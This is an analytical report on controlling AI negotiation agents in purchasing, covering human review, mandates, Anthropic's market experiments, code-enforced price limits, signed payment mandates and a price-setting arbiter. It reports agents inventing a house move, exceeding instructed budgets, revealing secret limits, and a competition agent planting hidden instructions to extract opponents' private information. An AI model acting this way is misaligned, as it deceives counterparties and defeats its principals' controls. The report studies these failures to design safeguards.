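| Distracted (catches 40%, flags 5%) | 8 | 12 | 49 | 94.3% | −$9,000 |
| Approving by habit (catches 5%, flags 1%) | 1 | 19 | 10 | 98.9% | −$5,000 |

On these assumptions, a distracted reviewer costs the company more than no reviewer. With 49 false alarms, the review breaks even only if the reviewer catches about half of the bad deals.

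The company can't diagnose the problem from the approval rate, because the perfect reviewer and the one who approves by habit both approve about 98% or 99% of deals. It could instead plant a few deals with known faults among the real ones, much as the organisers of Anthropic's experiment did with commands, and count how many the reviewer stops.

Reviewing fewer deals may also help. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select which outputs a person needs to see. Suppose it selects 100 deals, including 15 of the 20 bad ones, so that no person sees the other five. An attentive reviewer would catch 12 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 4 good deals, after reading a tenth as much. The same reviewer would catch 16 bad deals by reading everything attentively, but fewer than 12 if the full workload reduced their catch rate below 60%.

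### A four-part test

Sterz and colleagues' conditions, together with the evidence on attention, suggest four questions to ask about any arrangement for supervising a negotiation agent.

| Question | What the person needs | How the chair purchase could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person know? | The terms, the path to them and the alternatives forgone | The manager sees $198 but not the $188 offer with later delivery |
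| Can the person decide in time? | Enough time and attention at the real workload | The manager has ten minutes for 40 deals |
| Can the person change the result? | A power that still works when they use it | The agent has already sent a binding acceptance |
| Can the person bear the cost of using the power? | A refusal that the company can afford and won't hold against them | The old chairs are gone and new staff arrive on Monday |

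Asking what a manager would lose by refusing goes further than Sterz and colleagues' account of causal power, which treats an unattractive option as a real one. In a negotiation, refusing a deal can mean losing the seller, paying more elsewhere or going without the goods. With new staff arriving on Monday, the manager has the power to refuse the chairs at $198 but will almost certainly accept them. A second supplier with chairs in stock would make refusal practical without changing the manager's formal authority.

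## How far do instructions given in advance control the agent?

When an agent bargains unattended, its mandate is its main source of information about what the principal wants. In two experiments with real goods, instructions to bargain aggressively or ruthlessly had little measurable effect on what the agents got, while the choice of model had a clear effect. In the later experiment, the results fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented.

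### What a usable mandate contains

The company's instructions for buying the chairs (open at $160, stop at $220, finish within ten rounds) cover only price and time. The seller will probably bring up delivery, warranty or a different model. A mandate that covers such proposals has four parts.

| Part | Example for the chairs | What the agent might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities across issues | Each week of delay costs the company $2 a chair | Refuse a cheaper offer because delivery is later |
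| Reservation value | $220, or less if another supplier quotes less | Pay more than the chairs would cost elsewhere |
| Permitted trades | Delivery may be up to three weeks late; the model of chair may not change | Accept an inferior chair at $170 |
| Forbidden conduct | No invented quotes from rival suppliers | Bluff in the company's name |

The priorities have to be rates of exchange. Suppose the seller offers the chairs at $198 on time or at $188 three weeks late. If each week of delay costs $2 a chair, the late offer is equivalent to $194 and is better. At $5 a week, it is equivalent to $203 and is worse. An agent told only that "price matters more than delivery" can't work out which to accept. A rate may also need a cut-off, because a delay that does little harm this month could leave new staff without chairs next month.

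Companies can easily confuse a reservation value with a budget. The budget is what the company can spend, while the reservation value depends on what it would do without this deal. If another supplier would sell the same 200 chairs for $212 each, an agent that pays $218 each stays within its budget but wastes $1,200.

Deciding in advance which tactics to forbid is difficult because people's views of them are unstable. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that the tactics people endorse for a representative can change, often dramatically, after they interact with an artificial agent. A manager who has just dealt with a ruthless seller might authorise bluffs they would have ruled out a week earlier. A company could avoid this by setting one policy on tactics for all its agents.

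*When will negotiation agents be able to represent us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) lists accurate representation of the user as one of three themes for research on autonomous negotiators, along with a long-term perspective and user trust. Accurate representation is hard partly because there are so many possible deals. With 13 prices, four delivery dates and three lengths of warranty, there are 156 packages. No manager will rank them all, so the manager states a few rules and the agent has to infer the other preferences. People also leave out facts that seem too obvious to mention, and may not know what a week's delay is worth to them until someone offers a discount for it.

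NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents that would verify a user's instructions, objectives and rules. A signature could prove who gave the instructions, but they might still be incomplete.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The interviews took less than ten minutes each, and the answers went into the instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted goods, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

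The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged goods for only one market, an all-Opus one in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed until they had answered a survey.

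Random assignment makes the comparison between models fairly strong. Opus and Haiku each sold the same 44 items in different markets, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The table gives estimates adjusted for differences between the goods or the people, alongside the estimated effect of instructions to bargain aggressively.

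| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43) |
| Price a seller gets | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | About +$1 (p = 0.275) |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The mean price was $20.05, so a buyer with an Opus agent saved about 12%. Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, in which case the price estimates overstate how much better they haggled.

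The finding that aggressive instructions had "no significant effect" is weaker evidence than it may sound. The p-value for buyers implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Participants also chose their own style, and Claude judged whether their instructions were aggressive by reading the interviews. The data do rule out a large, reliable benefit from telling an agent to be tough.

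The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee told his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. The numbers in the instructions may have mattered too. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, almost entirely because they had set asking prices about $26 higher. Either the higher asking prices raised the final prices, or these sellers had more valuable goods.

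People with the weaker model barely noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Averages this close to the midpoint can hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but people's rankings of their own results also showed no clear preference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so a moderate preference for Opus could have gone undetected.

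Participants had seen the results of all four markets before they gave these answers. A purchasing manager will usually see only one price for the chairs, and is even less likely to notice that a better agent would have paid less.

Two incidents show gaps in the instructions. One agent judged its principal's taste well but didn't know what he owned, and bought him the same snowboard he already had. In an exchange about a day out with a colleague's dog, an agent blamed a delay on moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the role of a person online, and warns of the risks of using such a system without further safeguards. A purchasing agent that invented an office move could mislead a seller about how urgently the company needs chairs.

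The agents acted without human involvement, but Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

### Project Swap

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), directly measured how well the agents understood their principals. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's. The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 people took part.

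For any two of the ten books, the agent and its principal agreed on which was better 61% of the time. On average, an agent ranked about 27 of the 45 possible pairs correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The figure may understate the agents' usefulness, since misranking two books that someone likes almost equally does little harm. But an agent that understood a company's priorities no better than this would often make the wrong trade-off between price and delivery.

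The agents traded well given the information they had, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to missing information about the participants. When the researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, while the others also had to try to ensure that everyone went home with a book. Clubic reports that the ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher, whereas agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents on Haiku. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) gives the scale as 0 to 1. The cooperative instructions made agents twice as likely to accept a less preferred book, but lowered their scores only slightly.

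Clubic's conclusion that users gain more from a powerful model than from careful instructions goes too far, because the experiment compared two attitudes to bargaining and didn't test what would happen if the agents had more information about their principals. The score also used Claude's estimate of how the person would rank the books instead of the person's own ranking, so some of Opus's advantage may disappear when that estimate is wrong.

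Anthropic built the models, designed both experiments and recruited all the participants from its own staff. They probably know how to brief Claude better than most people do, so their instructions may have been unusually similar in quality. They were also trading inexpensive goods with colleagues. Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits from the finding that better models get better deals, although its finding that people didn't notice their losses is less favorable to the company.

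### Differences between principals

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) had people write instructions for agents that bargained as buyers and sellers, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. In the abstract for a talk on the study, Imas reports that the agents' outcomes varied, if anything, more widely than those between people.

*Agentic Interactions* reports that when the researchers paired the agents with different counterparties, the results depended at least as much on who had written the instructions as on the information or code that the agents shared, and often more. The writer's gender and personality helped predict the outcome even though the agent had no access to either, and sometimes the pattern was the reverse of the one between people. The paper calls skill at getting an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency" and finds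 that it varies considerably.

Participants in *Agentic Interactions* bargained over cars, according to notes from a talk about the paper. The notes describe prompts that only set strict boundaries, such as a minimum and maximum price, as bad, and rich sets of instructions as good. By that standard, the original mandate for the chairs is a bad prompt. The paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) reproduces, mentions the potential for "specification hazard", apparently the risk that instructions fail to express what the principal wants.

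### How both findings can hold

Anthropic acknowledges that its result on aggressive instructions is somewhat in tension with this study. Much of the tension can be explained by what each experiment varied. Anthropic compared a strong model with a weak one, whereas Imas and colleagues compared authors whose agents shared the same code.

Suppose a stronger model saves a buyer $8 a chair and a clearer mandate saves $5. If half of all buyers have the stronger model, and half of each group have the clearer mandate, the model accounts for 72% of the variance in price between buyers. With an even split, each factor adds the square of half its effect to the variance, which is 16 for the model and 6.25 for the mandate. If every buyer then switches to the stronger model, the mandate accounts for all the remaining variance, although it still saves $5. One experiment can therefore find that the model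 matters more, and another that it matters a great deal who writes the mandate, and both can be right.

The studies also differed in how people gave their instructions. In Project Deal, Claude asked people questions and software used their answers to set up each agent, which helped those who write poor prompts. Imas and colleagues let people write the instructions themselves, which left more room for differences in skill.

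Instructions can also either tell an agent how to bargain or give it facts about what the company wants. A capable model may already bargain well without being told to be tough, but no model can work out for itself that a week's delay costs $2 a chair. Project Deal found that the toughness of the instructions had little effect, while Project Swap traced most of its shortfall to missing facts. A company should therefore choose a capable model and focus on explaining what it wants.

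Bargaining style may still matter in other settings. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people designed and refined prompts for negotiation agents. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Entrants chose their own styles, so part of the difference may come from other features of their prompts.

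### People choose differently in advance

Even a complete and accurate mandate may differ from what the principal would do during the talks. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with simple agents that did exactly what their principals specified.

In two studies, people who programmed an agent were more generous and less willing to accept an unfair share than people who acted for themselves. In the first, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets between themselves and someone else. They offered 7.22 tickets on average when they programmed an agent to make the offer and 6.39 when they made it themselves. In the second, 198 people received an offer of two or three of the 20 tickets. Those who had programmed an agent in advance accepted 39% of the time, and those who answered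 directly accepted 62% of the time.

The third experiment suggests that the timing of the decision causes the difference. Some people stated in advance which offers they would accept, without using an agent. They accepted 46% of unfair offers, compared with 45% for people who programmed agents and 60% for people who played directly. de Melo and colleagues think that considering many possible offers makes people rely on general principles such as fairness. This explanation fits the first experiment less well, because people there specified only one offer.

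The last experiment was closer to the chair purchase. Ninety-six people sold mobile phones, bargaining over price, warranty and financing with a counterparty that never offered them more than 160 of a possible 760 points. Those who used an agent first trained it by responding to 21 example offers. They reached agreement 23% of the time, compared with 44% for those who negotiated directly, and made much smaller concessions. They earned nothing without a deal, so their firmness often cost them money.

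A manager could make the same choice with the chairs. Suppose the seller won't go below $215. When writing the mandate, the manager might consider any price over $205 unfair and tell the agent to refuse it. With new staff arriving on Monday, the manager might gladly pay $215. The earlier decision could be wiser, since it protects the company from giving in under pressure, or the manager may have overlooked the cost of having no chairs. To find out which, someone could ask the manager both what price would be fair and the most the company would pay rather than go without.

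### Asking better questions

Structured questions can reveal trade-off rates that people would struggle to state directly. Suppose the manager would rather have chairs three weeks late at $188 than on time at $198. Avoiding the delay is then worth less than $10 a chair to the manager, or $3.33 a week. If the manager would not accept the same delay at $194, avoiding it is worth more than $4 a chair, or $1.33 a week. Asking about late chairs at $191 would halve the remaining range.

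The company can also check whether the agent has understood the manager. The manager answers a few more comparisons that the agent doesn't see, and the company counts how many the agent predicts correctly, much as the researchers did with the books. According to Colliander, Project Swap suggests testing whether an agent has understood its client. A company could refuse to release an agent that fails on choices the manager feels strongly about.

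The interview also needs open questions, such as what the principal already owns or what would make a cheap deal useless, because questions about price and delivery wouldn't have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. Open questions take time, but a company can reuse many of the answers. As Liang and Xu point out, agents let firms bargain with suppliers they couldn't afford to negotiate with one by one, so both gains and systematic errors can spread across many deals. For example, if a mandate gives the wrong cost for late delivery, every purchase made under it has the same error.

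### Rehearsing the negotiation

A rehearsal shows what the mandate leads the agent to do. The company could run the chair purchase against simulated sellers with different minimum prices and proposals, then ask the manager which deals the company would have refused. One seller might offer the inferior chair at $170. Another should try to manipulate the agent. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in the MIT competition hid instructions in its messages that led opponents to disclose private information.

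Finding a rare fault takes many rehearsals. If a fault appears in 5% of negotiations, 20 rehearsals have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 60 have a 95% chance. Reading 60 transcripts of 2,000 words each would take the manager about eight hours. That is hard to justify for a single order of chairs but could be worthwhile for a mandate that the company will use hundreds of times. The manager could also check the final terms first and read only the transcripts of negotiations that ended in surprising terms.

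Rehearsal can also reveal a weak model, because running the same mandate with two models would show the gap between them, as it did in Project Deal. But simulated sellers may behave differently from real ones, so a good result in rehearsal doesn't guarantee a good result in a real negotiation. The MIT competition doesn't show how much rehearsal helps, because every entrant had time to test and refine their prompts, according to MIT Sloan.

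### Approving a bargaining plan

Before the first offer, the agent could turn the mandate into a plan for the manager to approve. For the chairs, the plan might be to open at $160 and reach $175 by round 5. If the seller is still above $200 in round 7, the agent would propose delivery three weeks later for $10 off. The manager could see from the plan how quickly the agent would concede.

The best evidence that people examine plans comes from coding, where users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions. This may be because plans contain more to object to, and a high rejection rate doesn't show that users rejected the right plans. Neither of Anthropic's market experiments included plan review. Zhu and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier studies in which people customised an agent and then let it negotiate alone. They note that these studies didn't address how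 much control the user should have.

Approving a plan gives the manager the most control when the agent follows a formula, because the manager can compute every offer beforehand. A language model may depart from a plan it has written, so the important limits still need to be enforced outside the model. If the seller proposes something the plan doesn't cover, the agent would also have to go back to the manager and ask. A plan that listed the intended purchases would probably have stopped the agent from buying the second snowboard, but it wouldn't have prevented the story about the new home, which the model made up during the conversation.

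## Which limits hold when nobody is watching?

A company can write the $220 limit on its chairs into the agent's instructions, or it can pass every offer through separate code that blocks any offer above the limit. Only the code is a hard limit, a restriction that holds whatever the language model outputs, though neither kind of limit guarantees a good deal. The best current models rarely break a simple price limit even when it appears only in their instructions. Code matters more for weaker models, for limits that take some calculation, and for a budget that many negotiations share.

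### Checking an offer before it leaves

A hard limit works only if the model has no other route to the seller or the money. The model proposes an offer, while separate software holds the login for the messaging system and the authority to pay. Suppose that in round 8 the agent wants to offer $198 a chair. The check could run like this:

1. The model fills in a form with the product, quantity, unit price, total and delivery date.
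2. The code multiplies 200 by $198 and compares the answer with the total on the form. A form that gave $195 as the total for all the chairs would fail here.
3. The code compares the price with $220, the product with the approved model of chair, and the delivery date with the latest acceptable one.
4. It sets aside $39,600 of the budget so that no other negotiation can spend the same money.
5. It copies the terms from the form into the message. If the model wrote the figures itself, the form could show $198 while the seller read $228.
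6. When the seller accepts and sends an invoice, the payment system compares it with the approved form before releasing any money.

The first four steps also have to run when the agent accepts an offer from the seller. If the company checked only the payment, the agent could agree to a contract at $230 and the payment system would then block the payment.

Someone also has to decide what happens when an offer exceeds a limit. In the simulated market of *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the software blocks any purchase above a buyer's budget and makes the model produce another action. This lets the talks continue without human intervention, but an agent that tried to pay $225 may pay $220 on its second attempt.

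Code can restrict the sequence of offers as well as the final price. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), which simulates freight negotiations, requires each carrier to stay between its reservation value and its target price, and never to ask for more than it asked before. These rules prevent a carrier from raising its price but allow it to drop to its reservation value in a single offer. For the chairs, the code could also cap each offer at the concession formula's value for that round, such as $175 in round 5. This would keep the agent from conceding too quickly, but also from raising its offer early to keep a seller who was about to leave.

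A hard limit can still be the wrong limit. If someone types $2,200 instead of $220, the code will enforce $2,200.

### How often models break instructed limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues had nine models negotiate over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. The researchers instructed buyers not to exceed the budget and sellers not to go below cost, but no code enforced either limit.

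| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the list price. The averages therefore depend on how many of these tight budgets the researchers included, and a company that sets a generous limit should expect fewer violations than the table shows. Skill at haggling didn't guarantee compliance, since o3, the strongest bargainer overall, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

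These are old models by now. In a more recent test by Zhang and colleagues, seven of the 13 models never committed a critical violation, such as breaking a price limit or making an invalid move, in 1,800 negotiations each. The worst model, Qwen3.6-Plus, committed one in 2.06% of its negotiations, or about 37.

The results are much worse when the model has to work out the limit itself. Liang and Xu instructed their agents to refuse loss-making contracts, but GPT-4o-mini entered into them in 36.2% of its negotiations. The same model had the lowest rate of overspending in the table above and no critical violations in the main test by Zhang and colleagues. In both tests, it only had to compare a price with a number in its prompt. A buyer in Liang and Xu's experiment had to calculate the expected profit from a quantity and a payment when demand was uncertain. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues,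 where profit depended on resale value and costs, 32.6% of the deals that GPT-4o-mini closed lost money.

The ability to reason before answering seems to help with this kind of limit. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the two models without it produced nearly all the loss-making contracts. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was in the same weak tier but could reason, had a loss-making rate of 2.9%, and the middle tier had 0.6%. The two models without reasoning were also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress. Either way, a company can avoid the problem by doing the arithmetic in code. If each week of delay costs $2 a chair, the code can lower the limit from $220 to $214 for delivery three weeks late.

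Liang and Xu conclude that instructions are enough for the stronger models and that weaker ones need an external check. Their data give some reason to check the stronger ones too. They ran 1,440 negotiations between the leading models of three providers, and one side lost money in three of the deals, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, a company making 10,000 purchases a year would see about 20 such deals. The check compares two numbers, which takes almost no computing, so there is little reason to rely on the instruction alone.

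Limits on what an agent may do can be harder to follow than limits on price. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

### Signed payment mandates

The checks described so far run on the buyer's computers. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced, the seller and the firms that handle the payment run the checks instead. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

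Before leaving, the user reads and approves a set of constraints on a screen that no language model controls. This creates a signed record called an open mandate. It can state, for example, a budget and the permitted payment methods, so it holds part of what this report calls the mandate. The agent then assembles an order with the seller, who signs the final terms. The agent signs a second record, the closed mandate, which authorises only that order.

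The seller's software checks the order against the user's constraints, and the firm that issues the payment credential checks the payment against them. Both have to use ordinary code for these checks, even if they use language models elsewhere. If the chairs came to $46,000 and the signed budget was $44,000, the firm would refuse to issue the credential, even if the seller had persuaded the agent to accept the price.

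This design can also keep the limit private. Under AP2, the record that contains the budget goes to the credential firm, the card networks and the seller's payment processor, so the seller doesn't need to see it. But the protocol allows one company to fill several roles, so a seller that processed its own payments might learn that the buyer would have paid up to $44,000.

Code can check only the constraints that someone has defined in advance. Anyone who wants a new type of constraint has to give it a name, a data format and a procedure for evaluating it. "Accept late delivery if the price falls by at least $2 a week" is easy to write in an agent's instructions, but in AP2 it would be useless until the seller's software could evaluate it too. The protocol also doesn't specify how the two sides communicate, so it doesn't affect how the agent bargains before reaching a final price.

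There is little evidence yet of how well AP2 works in practice. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment and had to build their own version to study it. They conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

### An arbiter that sets the price

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration that goes further and doesn't let the agents set binding prices at all. The agents can look for sellers and discuss what is on offer, but any prices they mention are only informational. Both sides have to get the binding price from an arbiter, a program that applies a fixed rule.

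Suppose a customer will pay at most $1,000 for a trip, the seller's minimum is $910 and the catalogue price is $1,050. The arbiter receives these figures privately, and neither language model is allowed to choose them. It takes the lower of the customer's ceiling and the catalogue price, which is $1,000, and calls this U. If the seller's minimum, S, is above U, there is no deal. Otherwise, the arbiter picks the price that maximises

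(U − price) × (price − S)

The first bracket is the customer's gain and the second is the seller's. The two gains always add up to $90, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains $45, at a price of $955. This is a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution. The customer then has to approve the offer before the system takes any money.

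For the chairs, with a ceiling of $220, a minimum of $180 and a catalogue price of $230, the arbiter would set a price of $200. That price wouldn't depend on which side had the better model, and anyone with the three figures could recompute it.

Each side can still bargain, though, by misstating its limit. If the company entered $200 as its ceiling, the price would fall to $190 and the company would save $2,000. But if the seller's true minimum were $205, the $200 ceiling would lose a deal that both sides wanted. Cognizant acknowledges that the rule doesn't ensure honest bids.

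It also acknowledges that the final price can reveal something about the private limits. When the ceiling is below the catalogue price, either side can calculate the other's limit exactly. A customer who entered $1,000 and paid $955 can double the price and subtract $1,000 to get the seller's limit of $910. A later hotel-booking version, in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), restricts repeated negotiations over an identical booking so that an agent can't probe for the hotel's minimum. This restriction doesn't protect the minimum once a deal has gone through, since a single price is enough for the calculation.

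The arbiter allows less flexibility than AP2. It deals only with price, so it leaves out timing, quality and cancellation terms, and any change in the customer's requirements means starting a new deal. The seller could never offer chairs three weeks late for $188, for example. To get around this, the agents could work out two or three complete packages in conversation and have the arbiter price each one. The company would then enter a separate ceiling for each package, such as $220 for delivery on time and $214 for delivery three weeks late.

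Cognizant calls the arbiter a minimum viable implementation. Both articles describe the company's own demonstrations, and neither compares the arbiter's prices with the prices agents reach by haggling freely.

### Procurement agents in use

Companies already use negotiation agents for purchases too small to occupy a human buyer. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart has deployed agents from Pactum for "tail-spend" contracts with thousands of suppliers. Tail spend is the many small purchases that make up a minor part of a company's costs. Liang and Xu also report that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. They cite the vendors' own websites for most of these claims.

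Liang and Xu cite a 2022 article by Van Hoek and colleagues for the advantage of reaching such small suppliers. If a buyer has too few staff to negotiate with each supplier, it probably also has too few to review each negotiation closely. The main limit on the agent is then the range that the buyer sets in advance. For a small supplier, the range might allow a discount of 2% to 5% and payment within 30 to 60 days, with anything else going to a person.

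Commercial systems typically surround the model with such rules. The number of suppliers shows that companies find the agents useful, but it is a poor measure of how well they are controlled. Better measures would be how often deals land at the edge of the permitted range and how often the agent hands a deal to a person.

### Bad deals that pass every check

An agent can always obey its price limit and still bargain badly. Zhang and colleagues compared the models they tested with a reference strategy calculated from the simulator's own rules. GPT-4o-mini did far worse than the other models, which earned 57% to 77% of the reference strategy's surplus. A simple program that conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer never committed a critical violation, but it earned 43% of that surplus.

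Some of the buyers that Zhu and colleagues tested even paid more than the list price when their budgets allowed it. Often, the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller then raised the price towards that figure. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way. Suppose the chairs have a list price of $205 each and the agent reveals that it can pay up to $220. If it then agrees to $215, the company pays $2,000 more in total than the list price, and a check against the $220 limit would not flag the purchase. Cognizant's arbiter would prevent this particular mistake because it never sets a price above the catalogue price.

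Agents may also stop looking too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. The researchers estimate that responding first gave a business an advantage of 10 to 30 times, and they warn that businesses could gain more from responding quickly than from making a better offer.

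That experiment measured how strongly agents preferred the first proposal, but not how much the preference harmed customers. Another result suggests that the harm can be large. When the agents got 100 search results instead of three, customers ended up worse off, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, so more of the early proposals were poor. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less inclined to favor the first proposal.

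A company can write code that makes the agent wait before accepting an offer. For the chairs, the software could block any acceptance until three sellers have made an offer or a day has passed. The company would occasionally miss a good offer that expired within hours.

Lowering the price limit is a cruder remedy. A $200 cap would stop the agent from paying $215, but it would also rule out every seller whose minimum price is between $200 and $220, including some whose chairs the company would have been glad to buy.

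Liang and Xu's data suggest that a check for loss-making deals would solve little of the problem. Of the joint value their agents failed to capture, excluding the cost of delay, 63.4% was lost to poor terms in deals that were acceptable to both sides, 24.4% to failed talks, and 12.2% to loss-making deals. Blocking a loss-making deal recovers the lost value only if the two sides go on to reach a better one.

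Price limits also don't restrict the other terms. Suppose the seller agrees to $198 but cuts the warranty from five years to one, and the longer warranty was worth $15 a chair. The company has lost $3,000, more than if the agent had paid an extra $10 a chair. A seller could also ask for payment in advance, a ban on returns or a promise to order again next year.

The safest response is to fix every term in a standard contract and let the agent change only a few listed fields. A check then blocks any other change, including concessions nobody thought to forbid. It also blocks improvements, such as free assembly in exchange for a flexible delivery date. Someone at the company needs to review the blocked offers, or it will lose good ones without knowing.

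### Many negotiations, one budget

A limit on each deal doesn't limit total spending. Suppose a company runs 40 negotiations at once, each capped at $50,000, with an overall budget of $1 million. Every deal can pass its own check while the company commits to spending $2 million. The number of negotiations can easily grow this large. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* simulates a separate negotiation, with its own price limit, for every pair of shipper and carrier, so five shippers and eight carriers would hold 40 negotiations at once.

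The company can also buy the same thing more than once. If the chair agent makes offers to five sellers and all five accept, the company has bought 1,000 chairs, even though each contract is below $220 a chair and for the right quantity.

The straightforward solution is step 4 of the check, in which the code reserves money before an offer goes out and releases it if the seller declines. With $1 million, the company could have 20 offers of $50,000 open at once. The code has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single operation. Otherwise, it could commit the last $50,000 to two negotiations. For the chairs, the code would also reserve the quantity, so only one seller at a time would hold an offer the company was bound to honour.

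Reserving money for every offer is cautious, because many sellers will decline. If each of the 40 sellers independently had a 30% chance of accepting, the company would expect to spend $600,000, and the chance of exceeding $1 million would be about 0.2%. It might reasonably make all 40 offers. But sellers' decisions are often correlated. If demand fell across the industry and the chance of acceptance rose to 60%, the expected spending would be $1.2 million.

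The company could avoid both problems by inviting offers instead of making them. The sellers would name their terms, and the code would let the agent accept offers one at a time until the money ran out. Sellers may take an invitation less seriously than a firm offer, and some of their offers may expire before the agent responds.

Signed mandates can help limit total spending, but only within each mandate. Aviv and colleagues explain that an agent may use one open mandate for several purchases only if the mandate's terms permit this and the purchases together stay within its cumulative limits. If a manager signed 40 separate mandates for $50,000 each, every one could pass its own check, so the company would still need a central record of what it had already promised.

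Small losses add up in the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran series of linked deals in which each agent carried its cash balance forward and paid operating costs. The five strongest models completed every series, with average final balances between $380 and $443. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one in four series, while GPT-4o-mini averaged about $21 and went bankrupt in half. A coded limit on cumulative losses, such as a rule that blocks new offers once an agent has overspent its monthly target by $10,000, would stop such a series early. The limit requires a target to compare the deals with, because without one, a poor price under a $220 cap does not count as a loss.

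## When should the agent come back and ask?

A hard limit can block a bad offer, but the agent can't infer from it what the company wants when the seller proposes something new. It has to refer that decision to a person. Every question takes up a manager's attention, and people who get too many requests start approving them by habit. The seller may also leave while waiting for an answer. The agent should therefore ask about the company's preferences only when the answer could change what it does and the likely gain outweighs these drawbacks. When it has no authority to continue alone, it has to ask regardless.

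### What should trigger a question

| Reason to ask | Example from the chair purchase | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit reached | The price passes $215, above which the mandate requires approval | A rule |
| An irreversible step | The agent is about to pay a deposit | A rule |
| An issue outside the mandate | The seller wants payment in advance | A rule, if the contract has a fixed list of terms |
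| Uncertainty about preferences | The seller offers a longer warranty for $8 a chair | The agent's own estimate |
| Suspected manipulation | A message contains instructions addressed to the agent | Filters for known tricks, otherwise the agent |
| An ethically doubtful tactic | The agent is about to hint at a rival quote | Mostly the agent |

Code can compare a price with $215 or recognise a payment, so these checks work even when the model flags no problem. New issues are harder to detect because the seller may raise them in the middle of a paragraph. With a standard contract, any change to a fixed term can trigger a question automatically.

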